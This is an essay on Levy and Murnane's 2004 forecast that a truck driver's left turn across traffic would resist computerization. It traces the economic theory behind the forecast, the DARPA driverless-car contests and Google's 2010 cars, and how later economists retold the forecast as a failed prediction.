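# Levy and Murnane's 2004 claim that driving in traffic would resist computerization

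## What Levy and Murnane claimed in 2004, and the theory behind it

In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), the American economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane examine how computers change people's work. Their second chapter uses a truck driver's left turn against oncoming traffic as an example of a task that computers could not easily take over. Six years later Google announced that its cars had been driving themselves on public roads, and writers on automation have since made the example a standard case of a failed forecast. The example's meaning depends on a theory of work that Levy and Murnane had developed with a third economist, David Autor, and on how firmly they stated the claim.

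Where people drive on the right, a left turn takes a vehicle across the path of oncoming cars. The turn is called unprotected if no red light stops those cars. Most drivers do what this turn requires without much thought: they find a gap, judge whether the approaching cars will keep their speed, and check that nobody is walking across the street they are about to enter.

Levy and Murnane came to the subject from labor economics and education. When Greer Bautz (2004) interviewed them for the Harvard Graduate School of Education, Levy was a professor of urban economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Murnane was a professor of education and society at Harvard. They had already written a book together about what schools should teach for a changing economy. MIT News reported that they did fieldwork for the new book on how people do their jobs.

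Levy and Murnane begin their book with a 1964 memorandum in which a committee that included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal warned President Lyndon Johnson that computers would soon create mass unemployment. They think the committee wrongly expected computers to soon process information in all the ways people do, when computers had mastered only some of them. So they ask which tasks people do better and which computers do better, what well-paid work that leaves, and how people can learn to do it. They spend most of the book answering the last two questions. They argue that schools should prepare children for "expert thinking", which means solving problems that have no routine solution, and "complex communication", which means conveying a particular interpretation of information. They use driving only as an example of what computers do badly.

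### The wording of the passage

The most widely circulated version of the passage comes from *Race Against the Machine* (2011), by the MIT professor Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee. WBUR, a Boston radio station, ran an excerpt from the book alongside its interview with Brynjolfsson, *Can We Win The 'Race Against The Machine'?*. In the passage as quoted there, a truck driver takes in a constant stream of information from his surroundings. A programmer could start by capturing that information with a video camera and other sensors. But making the turn involves so many factors that Levy and Murnane found it "hard to imagine discovering the set of rules that can replicate a driver's behavior". They conclude more generally that putting human knowledge into software is "at present" enormously difficult "for all but highly structured situations", and that computers "cannot easily substitute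 for humans" in jobs like truck driving.

Brynjolfsson and McAfee cut this text in four places and added words in square brackets in three. One of their additions is "jobs like truck driving" in the last sentence. It is probably fair, since Levy and Murnane listed truck driving among the hard cases elsewhere, but the excerpt does not show what it replaced. Nicholas Carr, a writer on technology, quotes the central sentence in *The Glass Cage* (2014) with "across" in place of "against" and without the word "discovering", so at least one version is inexact. The difference is small, though "discovering" makes the sentence more clearly about what programmers were likely to find out, and less about whether such rules exist.

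### Routine tasks and tacit knowledge

The theory behind the passage appeared a year before the book. Economists already knew that firms and industries that adopted computers also employed more college graduates. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003), Autor, Levy and Murnane objected that this correlation didn't explain what computers do that makes educated workers more useful. Using an approach called the task framework, they treated a job as a bundle of tasks and asked which of them a computer could do.

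Autor and his co-authors call a task routine if a machine can carry it out by following explicit programmed rules, and nonroutine if people do not understand its rules well enough to write them as computer code. A driver who covers the same streets every morning may well call the work routine, but the framework classes it as nonroutine. They also divided tasks into manual and cognitive (with cognitive tasks split further into analytic and interactive), and made a prediction for each of the four resulting groups.

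| | Routine | Nonroutine |
|---|---|---|
| **Cognitive** | Record-keeping, calculation, a bank teller's repetitive service. Computers replace much of this labor. | Medical diagnosis, legal writing, managing others. Computers make these workers more productive. |
| **Manual** | Sorting, repetitive assembly. Computers replace much of this labor. | Janitorial work, truck driving. Computers do little of either. |

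The case for putting driving in the last group rests on an idea from Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, who wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". Tacit knowledge is his term for what people know how to do but cannot fully put into words. Autor and colleagues quote a passage in which he says that no amount of schooling in the theory of the motorcar can replace a driver's skill. Polanyi was writing about people, and the three economists applied his idea to machines. They reasoned that if nobody can state the rules of a skill, nobody can program them. On this account, steering a car through city traffic and reading a scrawled check were both nonroutine, because they called for visual and motor abilities that no one could yet describe as a set of programmable rules.

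Levy and Murnane took that last judgment from neighboring fields, and their employment data could not test it. They cited *How the Mind Works* (1997), by the psychologist Steven Pinker, to support it, and in their acknowledgments they thanked two MIT computer scientists for clarifying points about artificial intelligence.

Two of their footnotes loosen the definition in ways that matter for driving. In one, they discuss a 1960 essay on whether machines would come to manage corporations, in which Herbert Simon, the economist and pioneer of artificial intelligence, pointed out that a controlled environment can substitute for flexibility. Moving a windshield into place seems to require sight and dexterity, but on an assembly line the car body and the glass arrive in predictable positions, so programmed instructions are enough. A city street is not controlled in this way. In the other footnote,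 they warn against assuming that a machine must reproduce everything a person does in order to take over the person's task. Cash machines took over many of a bank teller's functions without being able to verify a signature or make polite conversation. So even within the theory, driving could have become routine without anyone writing down what a driver knows, if engineers had made the road more predictable or found a different way of doing the job.

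### What the formal model covers

Autor and colleagues turned the framework into a small model of an economy, with this production function:

Q = (L_R + C)^(1−β) · L_N^β

Q is output, which sells at a price of one. L_R is labor in routine tasks, L_N is labor in nonroutine tasks, and C is computer capital, all measured in units of effective work. The number β lies between 0 and 1 and sets the weight of nonroutine work in production. Because L_R and C are added together, a unit of computer capital does exactly what a unit of routine labor does. That sum is multiplied by L_N, so more routine work, whether by people or computers, makes each unit of nonroutine labor more valuable. The only outside force in the model is the continuing fall in ρ, the price of computer capital.

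For example, suppose β is 0.5, so output is the square root of the product of routine and nonroutine input. The economy starts with 50 units of each kind of labor and no computers. Output is then 50, and each unit of labor earns 0.5. Computer capital also costs 0.5 per unit, so firms gain nothing by buying it.

Now the price of computer capital halves, to 0.25. No firm will pay a routine worker more than a computer costs for the same work, so the routine wage also drops to 0.25. Firms buy computers until there are four units of routine input for every unit of nonroutine labor, and at that ratio nonroutine labor earns 1.0, double its old wage. Some routine workers switch to nonroutine work. If 20 do, and each is half as productive there as the existing workers, nonroutine labor rises to 60 units and routine labor falls to 30. Total routine input grows to 240, of which computers supply 210,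 and output is 120. More generally, each 1 percent fall in ρ raises the nonroutine wage, relative to the routine wage, by 1/β percent.

Between 1970 and 1998, American employment shifted away from occupations heavy in routine tasks and toward those heavy in nonroutine analytic and interactive tasks. The shift was between 4 and 12 points on a percentile scale based on the 1960 workforce. Industries that invested most in computers accounted for the bulk of it, and the authors estimated that their model could explain 60 percent of the growth in relative demand for college-educated workers.

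Truck drivers hardly figure in the model. Autor and his co-authors expected computers neither to replace nonroutine manual workers nor to help them much, so they applied the model mainly to other kinds of task. A driver's work is not part of L_R, the routine labor, and does not really belong in L_N, the nonroutine labor, either. The researchers measured nonroutine manual work with a government rating of how much a job demands coordination of eye, hand and foot, for which bus driving is one of the examples. They found that such work declined in every decade from 1960, fastest before computers had spread. They took this trend as evidence neither for nor against the model and left the measure out of their industry analysis. The statistical success of the 2003 article therefore does not support the claim about the left turn, and a machine that makes the turn does not refute the article's findings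 about clerks and managers.

### The argument about driving, step by step

Levy and Murnane explain their reasoning about driving most fully in *How Computerized Work and Globalization Shape Human Skill Demands* (2005), a working paper they adapted from the book. They start from the premises that all human work involves processing information, even when a carpenter feels his hammer hit the nail, and that computers execute rules. They conclude that a computer can take over a piece of human information processing if the information can take a form that a computer can use and a series of rules can express the processing.

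Levy and Murnane distinguished two kinds of rules. Deductive rules follow from the logic of a process. For example, an airport kiosk checks whether the number on a credit card matches a reservation before it issues a boarding pass. Inductive rules are equations that statisticians estimate from past cases and then apply to new ones. Levy and Murnane's main example is the software that the mortgage company Fannie Mae supplied to brokers. Fannie Mae's statisticians took a large sample of approved mortgages and estimated how well fourteen items on the application predicted a default within four years. The software used the resulting equation to score new applicants.

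Levy and Murnane did consider statistical learning. They named neural networks, alongside regressions, among the sources of inductive rules, and described how such models take their parameters from "training samples" of historical cases. In a 2003 footnote, Autor and colleagues had observed that neural networks had so far played little part in the computer revolution. By 2005, the definition of a routine task had widened to include any task that deductive or inductive rules could describe well. Levy and Murnane still classed driving as nonroutine under this definition, which meant ruling out, for the time being, both hand-written programs and programs estimated from data.

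Levy and Murnane gave two reasons why computers could not do some tasks, and the left turn illustrates both. The first reason is that some information is hard to represent in a form that computers can analyze. A doctor meeting a patient listens to the words but also notices a broken-off sentence or a refusal to make eye contact. A truck driver in the middle of a turn uses what he sees and hears from the street and the sidewalk and what he feels through the brake pedal and the steering wheel. The second reason is that nobody can articulate the rules for some tasks. Even with all of the driver's information in a usable form, Levy and Murnane thought it unlikely that anyone could determine how he processes it. They again cited Polanyi and added the example of a parent who tries to explain how to ride a bicycle to a child, who still falls off a few times.

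Levy and Murnane coined the label "pure pattern recognition" for information processing that "at least today" no one could put into either deductive or inductive rules. A figure in the paper arranges tasks in three columns, from easy to hard to program. Arithmetic and issuing a boarding pass are in the left column, under deductive rules. Predicting a mortgage default and recognizing a spoken name are in the middle column, under inductive rules. The right column, for pure pattern recognition, has only two entries, writing a legal brief and a truck driver's left turn against traffic. Levy and Murnane paired these deliberately, because they thought computers' ability to replace work depended on whether anyone could find the rules for it, and a lawyer and a truck driver might be equally safe by that measure. Some earlier observers had focused on skill instead, with some expecting computers to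 replace the most skilled work and others the least skilled.

The weak step in the argument, in hindsight and arguably even then, is the move from tacit knowledge to the right-hand column. Polanyi's observation is a good reason to doubt that engineers could write down a driver's skill as deductive rules. It is a much weaker reason to doubt inductive rules, because estimating an equation from past cases does not require anyone to explain what they know. Levy and Murnane themselves say that recognizing a friend's voice rests on inductive rules, and few people could explain how they do that either. Since tacit skills can appear in the middle column, tacitness cannot explain why the left turn is in the right-hand one. That placement rested on a judgment about the technology of the time. The judgment was not foolish, because a mortgage model turns fourteen numbers into one probability, whereas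 a driver has to turn a continuous flow of sights and sounds into continuous action. But better sensors and more data could overturn it, and Polanyi's point made it seem more permanent than it was.

### How strong the claim was

The passage is cautiously worded. "Hard to imagine" and "cannot easily" express difficulty, and "at present" ties the general statement to 2004. In the first chapter, Levy and Murnane also write that the boundary between what people and computers do best shifts as computer scientists extend what computers can do. They treat another task, crossing a crowded room to pick an apple from a bowl, as an open problem. Any four-year-old can do it, they say, but it is extremely difficult to program and "yet to be solved". They told Bautz that the number of tasks computers can do "grows every year".

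But Levy and Murnane must have meant their claim to apply beyond 2004. They were advising schools, and a child in second grade that year would not look for a full-time job for another decade or more, so the boundary had to hold at least roughly for a while for their advice to be useful. In Chapter 1, they wrote that the boundary moves, but that it keeps moving in the same direction, toward a premium on expert thinking and complex communication. They promised to explain in the last chapter why this path is "likely to persist for some time". That chapter's title, "The Next Ten Years", is the closest they came to giving a time horizon, and it applies to the job market as a whole. They gave no date or probability for their claim about the left turn. Their hedging was also uneven, since in the same interview they described expert thinking and complex communication without qualification as skills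 that computers "cannot replicate".

Levy and Murnane probably meant that nobody in 2004 knew how to program the turn and that nobody was likely to work it out soon. This is a much weaker claim than calling it impossible, but it is still a prediction that could prove wrong.

In the 2005 paper, Levy and Murnane also made a separate prediction about employment. They listed truck driving, cleaning buildings and setting gems as nonroutine manual tasks, and concluded that computerization "should have little effect on the percentage of the workforce" that does such work. They inferred this from the difficulty of programming the tasks, but the prediction could hold even if the programming problem were solved, for instance if the machines cost more than the drivers or if regulators kept the machines off the road.

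## How machines learned to turn left across traffic, 2004 to 2010

When Levy and Murnane's book came out, the best public evidence about driverless vehicles supported their claim. On March 13, 2004, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon, held a race for driverless vehicles on a desert course without traffic from Barstow, California, to Primm, Nevada. It offered $1 million to the first team to finish within ten hours. Fifteen vehicles started, and The Washington Times (2004) reported that eight did not get through the first mile. Sandstorm, a Humvee that a Carnegie Mellon University team had converted, went the farthest, covering about seven and a half miles before it ran off the edge of a switchback. It also had more human help than its rivals. Scientific American described fourteen people at workstations that morning, going over every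 meter of the route to set the vehicle's speed and direction.

DARPA (2014) and Carnegie Mellon University's *No team finishes DARPA's Grand Challenge, but look how far they've come* both give the length of the course as 142 miles. The newspaper's "roughly 150" is probably the same distance rounded. By either figure, the best vehicle covered about 5 percent of the course.

Many roboticists had expected no better. Chris Urmson, who worked on the Carnegie Mellon vehicles, told the Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute (2010) that the consensus in his field in 2003 was that the race was "too hard". So people inside the field had shared Levy and Murnane's mistaken doubts about driving.

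In October 2005, five vehicles finished a second, 132-mile desert race, which Stanford University's entry won in 6 hours and 53 minutes. The course still did not require vehicles to judge the speed of an oncoming car.

### The 2007 Urban Challenge

DARPA designed its third contest around traffic. On November 3, 2007, it sent driverless vehicles onto the streets of a former air force base in Victorville, California, to drive about 60 miles while obeying the state's traffic rules. The speed limit was generally 30 mph, and lower in many places. *Junior*, a paper by Montemerlo, Becker and colleagues on Stanford's car, lists left turns across oncoming traffic among the maneuvers the contest specifically required.

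Eighty-nine teams applied, and DARPA invited 35 of them to eight days of qualifying tests. One of the three test courses, Area A, came close to testing Levy and Murnane's example. The robots had to merge into and turn across a stream of human-driven cars without waiting too long for a gap. Urmson, Anhalt and colleagues (2008) say in *Autonomous Driving in Urban Environments* that this was the hardest test for many of the vehicles. On one run, Junior had to cross a lane with seven cars in it and join another with four, and it pulled safely into gaps of eight seconds. According to DARPA, robots struck only one of the traffic cars in the eight days.

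Eleven teams reached the final, where DARPA added 30 Ford Tauruses with professional drivers. Urmson and colleagues put the number of human-driven cars at 50, which is closer to DARPA's count of all the vehicles on the course. Six robots finished, three of them without any human intervention. Carnegie Mellon's Boss, a modified Chevrolet Tahoe, won, about 19 minutes ahead of Junior. Officials stopped TerraMax, a military truck, in a parking lot as it was about to drive into a building.

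There were at least two collisions between vehicles in the final, though Urmson and colleagues mention only one. *The MIT–Cornell Collision and Why It Happened* (Fletcher, Teller and colleagues, 2008) uses the webcast and the vehicles' logs to identify two low-speed collisions and five close calls between robots. Three of the close calls involved a left turn. In one of these, MIT's robot Talos was waiting to turn left while another robot, Ben, approached. Ben stopped at the intersection, so Talos's software calculated that Ben would never arrive, and Talos began to turn. Then Ben started moving again. Talos's software only counted an object as moving if it was going faster than 3 meters per second, so it registered the slowly advancing Ben as a fixed obstacle. A human driver would probably have wondered why Ben had stopped and expected it to start again.

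The contest was easier than city driving in several ways. DARPA gave every team a digital map of the course. The course had no traffic lights, and the rules excluded pedestrians. A person in a chase car followed each robot and could halt it by radio. DARPA officials paused Junior for 78 minutes in total, mostly because of trouble elsewhere on the course. Even so, three years after the book appeared, cars with nobody inside them were turning left across the path of human drivers. Google's announcement, which writers usually cite against Levy and Murnane, came almost three years later.

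### How the cars made the turn

Both teams relied mainly on lasers and radar. A unit on Junior's roof spun 64 lasers up to 15 times a second and measured the distance to whatever they hit, while five radars detected moving vehicles. Boss had similar equipment, plus two pods above its front doors that could swivel to point a laser and a radar down the road it was about to cross. Urmson and colleagues thought direct measurements of distance and speed would be more useful in the contest than camera images, which hold more information but are harder to interpret. These sensors let the engineers largely avoid the difficulty Levy and Murnane had seen in turning a driver's view into usable data.

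The software then had to pick out the other vehicles. Junior's program compared two laser scans taken a moment apart. If an object appeared where the earlier scan had shown empty space, something had moved. The program then used a method called a particle filter to generate many guesses, each a rectangle with a particular size, position and speed. It used the next scans to find which guesses fit best. It usually started tracking a vehicle within three sightings and then kept estimating its position, heading, speed and size.

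To decide whether to go, Boss's software used the map to find the lanes that the turn would cross. For each of these lanes it worked out how long a gap Boss needed:

T_required = T_action + T_delay + T_spacing

T_action is the time Boss needs to get through the intersection from a standstill, at a gentle acceleration. T_delay is the longest lag in the car's own systems, and T_spacing is a safety margin between vehicles. For a lane that Boss was going to join, the software also allowed time to get up to speed. It then estimated when each oncoming vehicle would arrive:

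T_arrival = d / v

Here d is the vehicle's distance from the point where the two paths meet. For v, the software added one standard deviation to its estimate of the vehicle's speed, in case the estimate was too low. Boss could go if the earliest arrival was later than T_required in every lane. This had to stay true for a full second, because the tracking software sometimes briefly lost track of a vehicle.

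Junior's rule set thresholds for the speed and distance of vehicles in certain "critical zones" around the intersection. *Multiagent Interactions in Urban Driving* (Beeson, O'Quin and colleagues, 2008) describes an even simpler rule from a team in Austin, Texas, whose algorithms were largely the work of undergraduates. The team's car divided distance by speed and waited for a gap of at least ten seconds. It reached the qualifying tests but not the final, and the team mostly blamed a short development schedule and hardware faults.

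Once the way was clear, Boss's planning software generated possible paths through the turn and scored them on their smoothness and their distance from obstacles and from the center of the lane. The car then followed the best one. Junior chose its path in a similar way, but its route planner also added time to its estimate for any route with a left turn across traffic, because of the risk. As a result, Junior sometimes made a small detour to avoid such a turn, the maneuver Levy and Murnane had chosen as their example.

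As an illustration, with round numbers that come from neither team, suppose a car starts from rest, accelerates at 2 m/s², and must travel 17 meters to clear the oncoming lane. It covers ½ × 2 × t² meters in t seconds, so it needs √17, or about 4.1, seconds. A margin of 1.5 seconds for delay and spacing brings the total to 5.6 seconds. An oncoming car at 30 mph (13.4 m/s) travels about 75 meters in that time, so it must be at least that far away when the turn begins. If the estimate of its speed has a standard deviation of 1 m/s, Boss's rule would require about 81 meters.

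These distances help explain the swiveling pods. Boss's roof laser had a maximum range of 70 meters, while the radars in the pods could reach 200 meters. A truck that had to travel 30 meters to get clear and accelerated at 1 m/s² would need even more room, about 124 meters by the same calculation.

### Whether the engineers had found the rules

Levy and Murnane had found it hard to imagine anyone discovering the rules behind a driver's behavior. The software in Boss and Junior was partly statistical, because both cars had to estimate the positions and speeds of other vehicles from noisy measurements. But Junior's particle filter was not an inductive rule in Levy and Murnane's sense, since it made new estimates from each new series of scans.

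In both cars, a hand-written rule determined when to turn, and people adjusted its thresholds by trial and error. After Junior proved too cautious in the qualifying tests, the Stanford team reduced the distances it required for merging. In the final, Junior turned left from a stop sign with an uncomfortably small gap in front of a robot traveling at 20 mph, and the chase car's drivers paused the other robot. DARPA found that Junior had broken no rules, but Montemerlo and colleagues concluded that they had set the thresholds too low for faster traffic.

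In Levy and Murnane's terms, the test for a gap in traffic is a deductive rule, because it follows from simple facts about distance, speed and time. Surprisingly, they had put the left turn at the opposite end of their scale, under pure pattern recognition. The test is a rule, so this first success at the turn did not depend on a computer learning from examples of human driving.

With this rule, the engineers had found a different way of doing the job from the one people use, a possibility that the 2003 article had allowed for. Drivers don't time reflected laser light or add a standard deviation to the speed of an approaching car. Polanyi was still right that drivers know more than they can tell, but the engineers didn't need drivers to explain how they judge a gap in order to program a car to do it on this course.

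### What the gap calculation leaves out

A driver at an intersection in a real city must do much more than judge a gap. The year before the contest, the Federal Highway Administration's *Task Analysis of Intersection Driving Scenarios* (2006) analyzed a left turn at a light that has just turned yellow. It divides the turn into five segments, from the approach to the turn itself, and lists 34 tasks, some of them repeated across segments. For each task, it specifies what the driver must perceive, judge and physically do.

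Just before turning, the driver has to check that the car behind is not too close, that nobody on the cross street is running the red light, and that no pedestrians or cyclists are in the crosswalk or about to enter it. Oncoming drivers may flash their headlights to signal that they will not stop, or another driver may wave the turning car through, but Boss's formula has no term for either signal.

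The analysis also shows how much a program needs beyond a list of subtasks. Any driver can follow the instruction to determine whether a pedestrian is about to step into the road, but a programmer would need a description of what such a person looks like, which the analysis doesn't include. On this point, the argument from tacit knowledge was still strong in 2007. Montemerlo and colleagues acknowledged that Junior could not handle traffic lights and that they had not tested it around pedestrians or bicycles.

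The calculation also depends on a complete list of oncoming vehicles, and a bus waiting to turn the other way can hide a whole lane. The Federal Highway Administration's analysts assumed a clear view in their scenario because drivers respond to a blocked view in such varied ways that the analysts thought it impractical to model. Even a partly hidden vehicle caused an error in the 2007 final, when an oncoming robot hid part of the chase car behind it. Boss's software wrongly classified the chase car as entering Boss's lane, and Boss swerved and ended up very close to a concrete barrier.

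In the 2006 analysis's crash data, an oncoming vehicle hit the turning one in 76 percent of crashes during left turns across traffic. The most common cause was that the driver misjudged the gap in oncoming traffic. A machine that measures distance and speed directly has an advantage in judging that gap.

### Google's announcement in October 2010

On October 9, 2010, Google announced that its cars had driven themselves more than 140,000 miles on public roads in California, including Lombard Street in San Francisco and Hollywood Boulevard, in ordinary traffic. The project grew directly out of the DARPA contests. Sebastian Thrun of the Junior team led it, and Urmson of the Boss team and Michael Montemerlo of the Junior team worked on it. The cars used many of the same kinds of sensors as Boss, but the Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute reported that a video camera and new software also let them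 detect traffic signals and pedestrians, neither of which had been part of the 2007 contest.

The 140,000 miles include driving with some human help, which the institute described as slight. The institute said the cars had driven just over 1,000 miles with no human intervention, less than 1 percent of the total. Neither figure separates freeway driving from left turns in town, so the mileage is weak evidence of how well the cars made the turn.

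Google always had a trained safety driver behind the wheel, ready to take over. Guynn (2010), in *Google is testing self-driving cars*, describes these drivers as software engineers. A trucking company that used the same arrangement would have needed as many people in its cabs as before. Thrun called the project "very much in the experimental stage", as quoted in The Next Web's *Google has self-driving cars… Self-driving cars!* (2010).

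The cars also depended on detailed maps, which Google made by first sending out vehicles with human drivers to record the roads. Such a map partly serves the purpose of a controlled environment in a factory, without requiring anyone to rebuild the streets. It gives the software the location of the lanes, so the software mainly has to handle things that move or have changed.

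## How the claim became a standard example of a failed forecast, 2011 to 2018

In *Race Against the Machine* in 2011, Brynjolfsson and McAfee set the left-turn passage beside Google's announcement to show that computers were improving faster than even specialists expected. They explained why with an old story in which an inventor asks his emperor for one grain of rice on the first square of a chessboard, two on the second, four on the third and so on. The amounts stay manageable for half the board and soon become absurd. Brynjolfsson and McAfee counted one doubling of computing power every 18 months from 1958, when the US government first listed information technology as a category of business investment. By that rough count, computers reached the middle of the board in 2006, between the 2004 forecast and the driverless car of 2010, so the two examples suited the argument well.

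They were polite about the forecast. In the excerpt that WBUR published, they call Levy and Murnane's book "carefully researched" and note that the failed desert race of 2004 supported its conclusion. They agree that driving on populated roads is "an enormously difficult task", but add that it is "not impossible either" and that the challenge "has largely been met". Levy and Murnane had never called it impossible, so "not impossible either" corrects a stronger claim than the one they made.

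The verdict also came early, while Google's cars still carried safety drivers. Brynjolfsson and McAfee mention these drivers only as something Google thought the law required, but the cars had driven less than 1 percent of their miles with no human help, so the drivers were more than a legal formality. Brynjolfsson and McAfee also thought the software probably had better awareness and reactions than any human driver, and noted that the only accident happened when another car hit a Google car from behind. This accident record is weak evidence about the software, because the safety drivers were there to prevent accidents.

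### From one example to a new theory

Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, used the same two events to argue that the task framework no longer worked. Carl Benedikt Frey was at the Oxford Martin School, a research institute at the University of Oxford, and Michael Osborne was in the university's engineering department. In their introduction, they quoted the left-turn sentence, followed it with Google's announcement, and concluded that existing frameworks could not explain technology that goes beyond routine tasks. They later treated the 2003 article's remark about city traffic and scrawled checks in the same way.

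They attributed both failures to data. With enough samples of handwriting, a programmer can measure how well a program reads and keep improving it, even if nobody can explain how people read. For driving, they pointed to the detailed three-dimensional maps that Google had built from its cars' data. They predicted that legal writing and truck driving "will soon be automated". Levy and Murnane had put almost exactly the same pair at the hard end of their scale.

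Frey and Osborne kept the production function of the 2003 model and changed what goes into it:

Q = (L_S + C)^(1−β) · L_NS^β

L_S is labor in tasks susceptible to computerization, L_NS is labor in all other tasks, and C is computer capital, as before. Truck drivers, who had hardly figured in the original model, now belonged in L_S.

L_NS is the total labor in three kinds of task that engineers could not yet automate because of what Frey and Osborne called engineering bottlenecks. Perception and manipulation means making sense of a cluttered scene and handling irregular objects. Creative intelligence means producing ideas or objects that are new and valuable, and social intelligence covers work such as negotiation, persuasion and care. Frey and Osborne argued that it was already largely possible to automate almost any task outside these bottlenecks, given enough data.

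Frey and Osborne in effect relied on Google's success with self-driving cars to exempt driving from a bottleneck to automation that would otherwise seem to cover it. They write that robots still have trouble identifying objects in "a cluttered field of view" and that unstructured surroundings make a job harder to automate, and a busy intersection fits that description. But they thought a computer could drive more safely than a person because its sensors can detect what is ahead and behind at the same time, it never gets distracted, and stored maps make navigation much simpler.

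### How Frey and Osborne scored occupations

Frey and Osborne started with O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes the tasks, skills and abilities in each occupation. Matching it to employment statistics gave them 702 occupations. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they read the descriptions of the 70 they felt most confident about labeling and labeled each one by hand. They gave an occupation a 1 if state-of-the-art equipment could do every task in it, given enough data, and a 0 if not.

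Next they chose nine O\*NET variables to represent the bottlenecks. Finger dexterity, manual dexterity and work in cramped spaces stood for perception and manipulation. Originality and knowledge of the fine arts stood for creative intelligence. For social intelligence they used social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and assisting and caring for others.

They then used a statistical method called a Gaussian process classifier to estimate how the labels depended on the nine variables, and to extend the pattern to all 702 occupations. The method estimates a hidden score, f, for each occupation and converts it into a probability:

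P = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a score of 1.32 gives about 0.79. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, in this case ones that turn the nine ratings into the score f. Frey and Osborne chose a version that favors smooth functions, so occupations with similar ratings get similar scores. It also allows one rating to matter only when another is high, which a simple weighted sum does not. For an occupation unlike any of the labeled ones, the probability moves toward 0.5.

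Frey and Osborne tested the classifier a hundred times, each time training it on a random half of the 70 labeled occupations and having it predict the labels of the other half. On average, when one occupation was labeled 1 and another 0, the classifier gave the first a higher probability about 89 percent of the time, compared with about 83 percent for a simpler linear model. The test shows that the researchers' judgments followed a consistent pattern in the nine variables, but not that they were right, because there was no record of automated occupations to compare them with.

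Occupations with a probability of computerization above 0.7 accounted for 47 percent of US jobs in 2010. Frey and Osborne called these jobs "at risk", perhaps over the next decade or two. Another 19 percent of jobs fell between 0.3 and 0.7, and 33 percent fell below 0.3.

Frey and Osborne said they were not estimating how many jobs would disappear, since that also depended on wages, the price of equipment, regulation and public acceptance. Yet they went beyond judging what machines could do and made a forecast about workers when they wrote that most workers in transportation and logistics "are likely to be substituted by computer capital".

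### The scores for drivers

The appendix gives these probabilities for people who drive on public roads:

| Occupation | Probability | Hand label |
|---|---|---|
| Driver/sales workers | 0.98 | None |
| Taxi drivers and chauffeurs | 0.89 | 1 |
| School and special-client bus drivers | 0.89 | None |
| Heavy and tractor-trailer truck drivers | 0.79 | None |
| Light truck and delivery drivers | 0.69 | 1 |
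| Transit and intercity bus drivers | 0.67 | 1 |
| Ambulance drivers and attendants | 0.25 | None |

Frey and Osborne had labeled three of these occupations automatable before they ran the classifier, so those three scores partly reflect their own opinion. They had not labeled heavy truck drivers, but the training data included taxi, delivery and bus drivers as well as operators of industrial trucks, all labeled automatable. The ratings for those occupations are probably similar to a trucker's, so the truckers' score of 0.79 also depends partly on the researchers' judgment.

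Frey and Osborne treated the labels as possibly mistaken, so the classifier could override a label that did not fit the overall pattern. It rated delivery drivers and transit bus drivers as medium risk, just below the 0.7 cutoff for high risk, even though the researchers had been confident that machines could do every part of both jobs.

A bigger problem is that none of the nine variables measures what Levy and Murnane had found difficult about the left turn. The three variables for perception and manipulation cover hands and cramped spaces, but not judging the speed of an oncoming car or noticing a pedestrian. Differences between the driving jobs' scores therefore come mostly from other parts of the work. Ambulance drivers probably score low because they also care for patients. Driver/sales workers, who drive a route and sell or deliver goods, score 0.98, while delivery drivers score 0.69,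 and it is hard to believe that their driving differs that much. Frey and Osborne had already accepted that a machine could turn left across traffic when they labeled taxi drivers as automatable, so the truck driver's 0.79 is not evidence that it can.

### How the wording changed

Brynjolfsson and McAfee introduced the passage by writing that the 2004 book "asserts that it is not automatable". That is stronger than what Levy and Murnane wrote, but readers could check it against the quotation that follows, which keeps the qualifiers "at present" and "cannot easily".

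Frey and Osborne wrote that Levy and Murnane had asserted that driving in traffic is "insusceptible to automation". They quoted only the sentence about the left turn, which left out both of those qualifiers and kept only "hard to imagine". They were probably working from Brynjolfsson and McAfee's 2011 book, since they name its section on Google's cars and end their quotation where the book has an ellipsis.

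The Oxford economist Daniel Susskind opens *Re-Thinking the Capabilities of Technology in Economics* (2018) with a list of tasks that economists had wrongly considered safe from computers. Driving comes first, and the list also includes medical diagnosis, waiting tables and identifying a bird from a glimpse. Susskind attributes the claim about driving to the 2003 article and states it mildly, saying that the task "could not be readily automated". But he then restates the theory behind it as the claim that machines "cannot perform" nonroutine tasks, with no reference to time. In this version, a judgment about what programmers could do in 2004 has become a general law about machines, which a single counterexample could refute.

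Susskind's counterexample is "a type of driverless car" that appeared two years after the article. He does not name it, but the date matches DARPA's second desert race, in which no vehicle had to cross oncoming traffic. In a footnote, he thanks Frank Levy for pointing out that the Society of Automotive Engineers distinguishes five levels of vehicle autonomy and that these early cars were at a low one. The scale runs from help with steering or speed to driving anywhere without a person, so the date on which the forecast failed depends on which level a critic means, and the retellings rarely specify one.

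### The dispute over tacit knowledge

The economists who worked on the task framework had to explain how machines could drive if nobody could state the rules of driving. Autor (2014), in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, accepted that computers had entered areas that seemed off limits a few years earlier, and gave driving as his first example. But he thought Polanyi's observation still explained how engineers automated such tasks, and that they had two ways to get around unstated rules.

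One approach was machine learning, in which a program estimates a rule from examples. Autor used the example of recognizing a chair. A programmer who lists the features of a chair, such as legs, a seat and a back, will exclude some chairs, and a looser list will include tables. A program trained on many labeled pictures can estimate which features make an object likely to be a chair, without anyone stating the rule. Autor described such programs as "inferring the rules that we tacitly apply". He was unsure how far the method would go, since a chair is made for sitting on, and a program that only compares appearances may miss this.

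Autor called the other way environmental control, which is Herbert Simon's old point that a controlled environment can substitute for flexibility. Autor noted that even ordinary cars depend on it, since they need paved roads.

Autor used Google's car as an example of environmental control rather than of machine learning, comparing it to "a train running on invisible tracks". He wrote that it navigated by matching its sensor readings to maps on which people had painstakingly marked every road, signal and sign. The car could brake for a pedestrian, but it prompted its human operator to take over if it met an unexpected detour or a police officer directing traffic where the map showed a signal.

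Brynjolfsson and McAfee, by contrast, had counted the mapping data as part of the achievement, and thought Google's engineers had met Levy and Murnane's challenges "head-on", without shortcuts. Autor has the better argument about driving in general, because a person can drive down a street without a map of it. But his comparison fits the left turn less well, because no map can show when an oncoming car will arrive.

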